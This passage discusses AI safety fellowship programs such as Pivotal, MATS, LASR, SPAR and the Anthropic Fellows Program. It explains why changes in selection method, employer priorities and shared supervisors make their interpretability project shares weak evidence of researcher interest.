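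A program can also change how it selects fellows between years. Pivotal runs a nine-week fellowship in London that covers technical safety, governance, technical governance and risks involving both AI and biology. Until 2025 it chose fellows first and then found mentors for them. It then began listing mentors first and having people apply to them, as MATS does. This change could make its share of interpretability projects differ between 2024 and 2025 even if applicants' interests stayed the same.

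Fellowships run by AI companies are limited as evidence for a different reason. Anthropic has its own interpretability team, so the share of interpretability projects in the Anthropic Fellows Program would mostly reflect what one employer wanted from its fellows. LASR has the same problem to a lesser degree. Three of the nine supervisors on its latest list work at AISI and three have positions at Google DeepMind, so a change of priorities at either could change what the next cohort works on.

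The programs also share many of their people. Schoots supervised at LASR in 2023 and was on MATS's interpretability list in 2024. Heimersheim has supervised projects at both SPAR and LASR. LASR now lists two former MATS fellows, Callum McDougall and Bartosz Cywiński, as supervisors. It also lists Felix Hofstätter, who was a fellow on Ward's team in 2023. Because of this overlap, finding the same pattern at LASR and SPAR as at MATS would be weaker confirmation than finding it in three separate groups of researchers.
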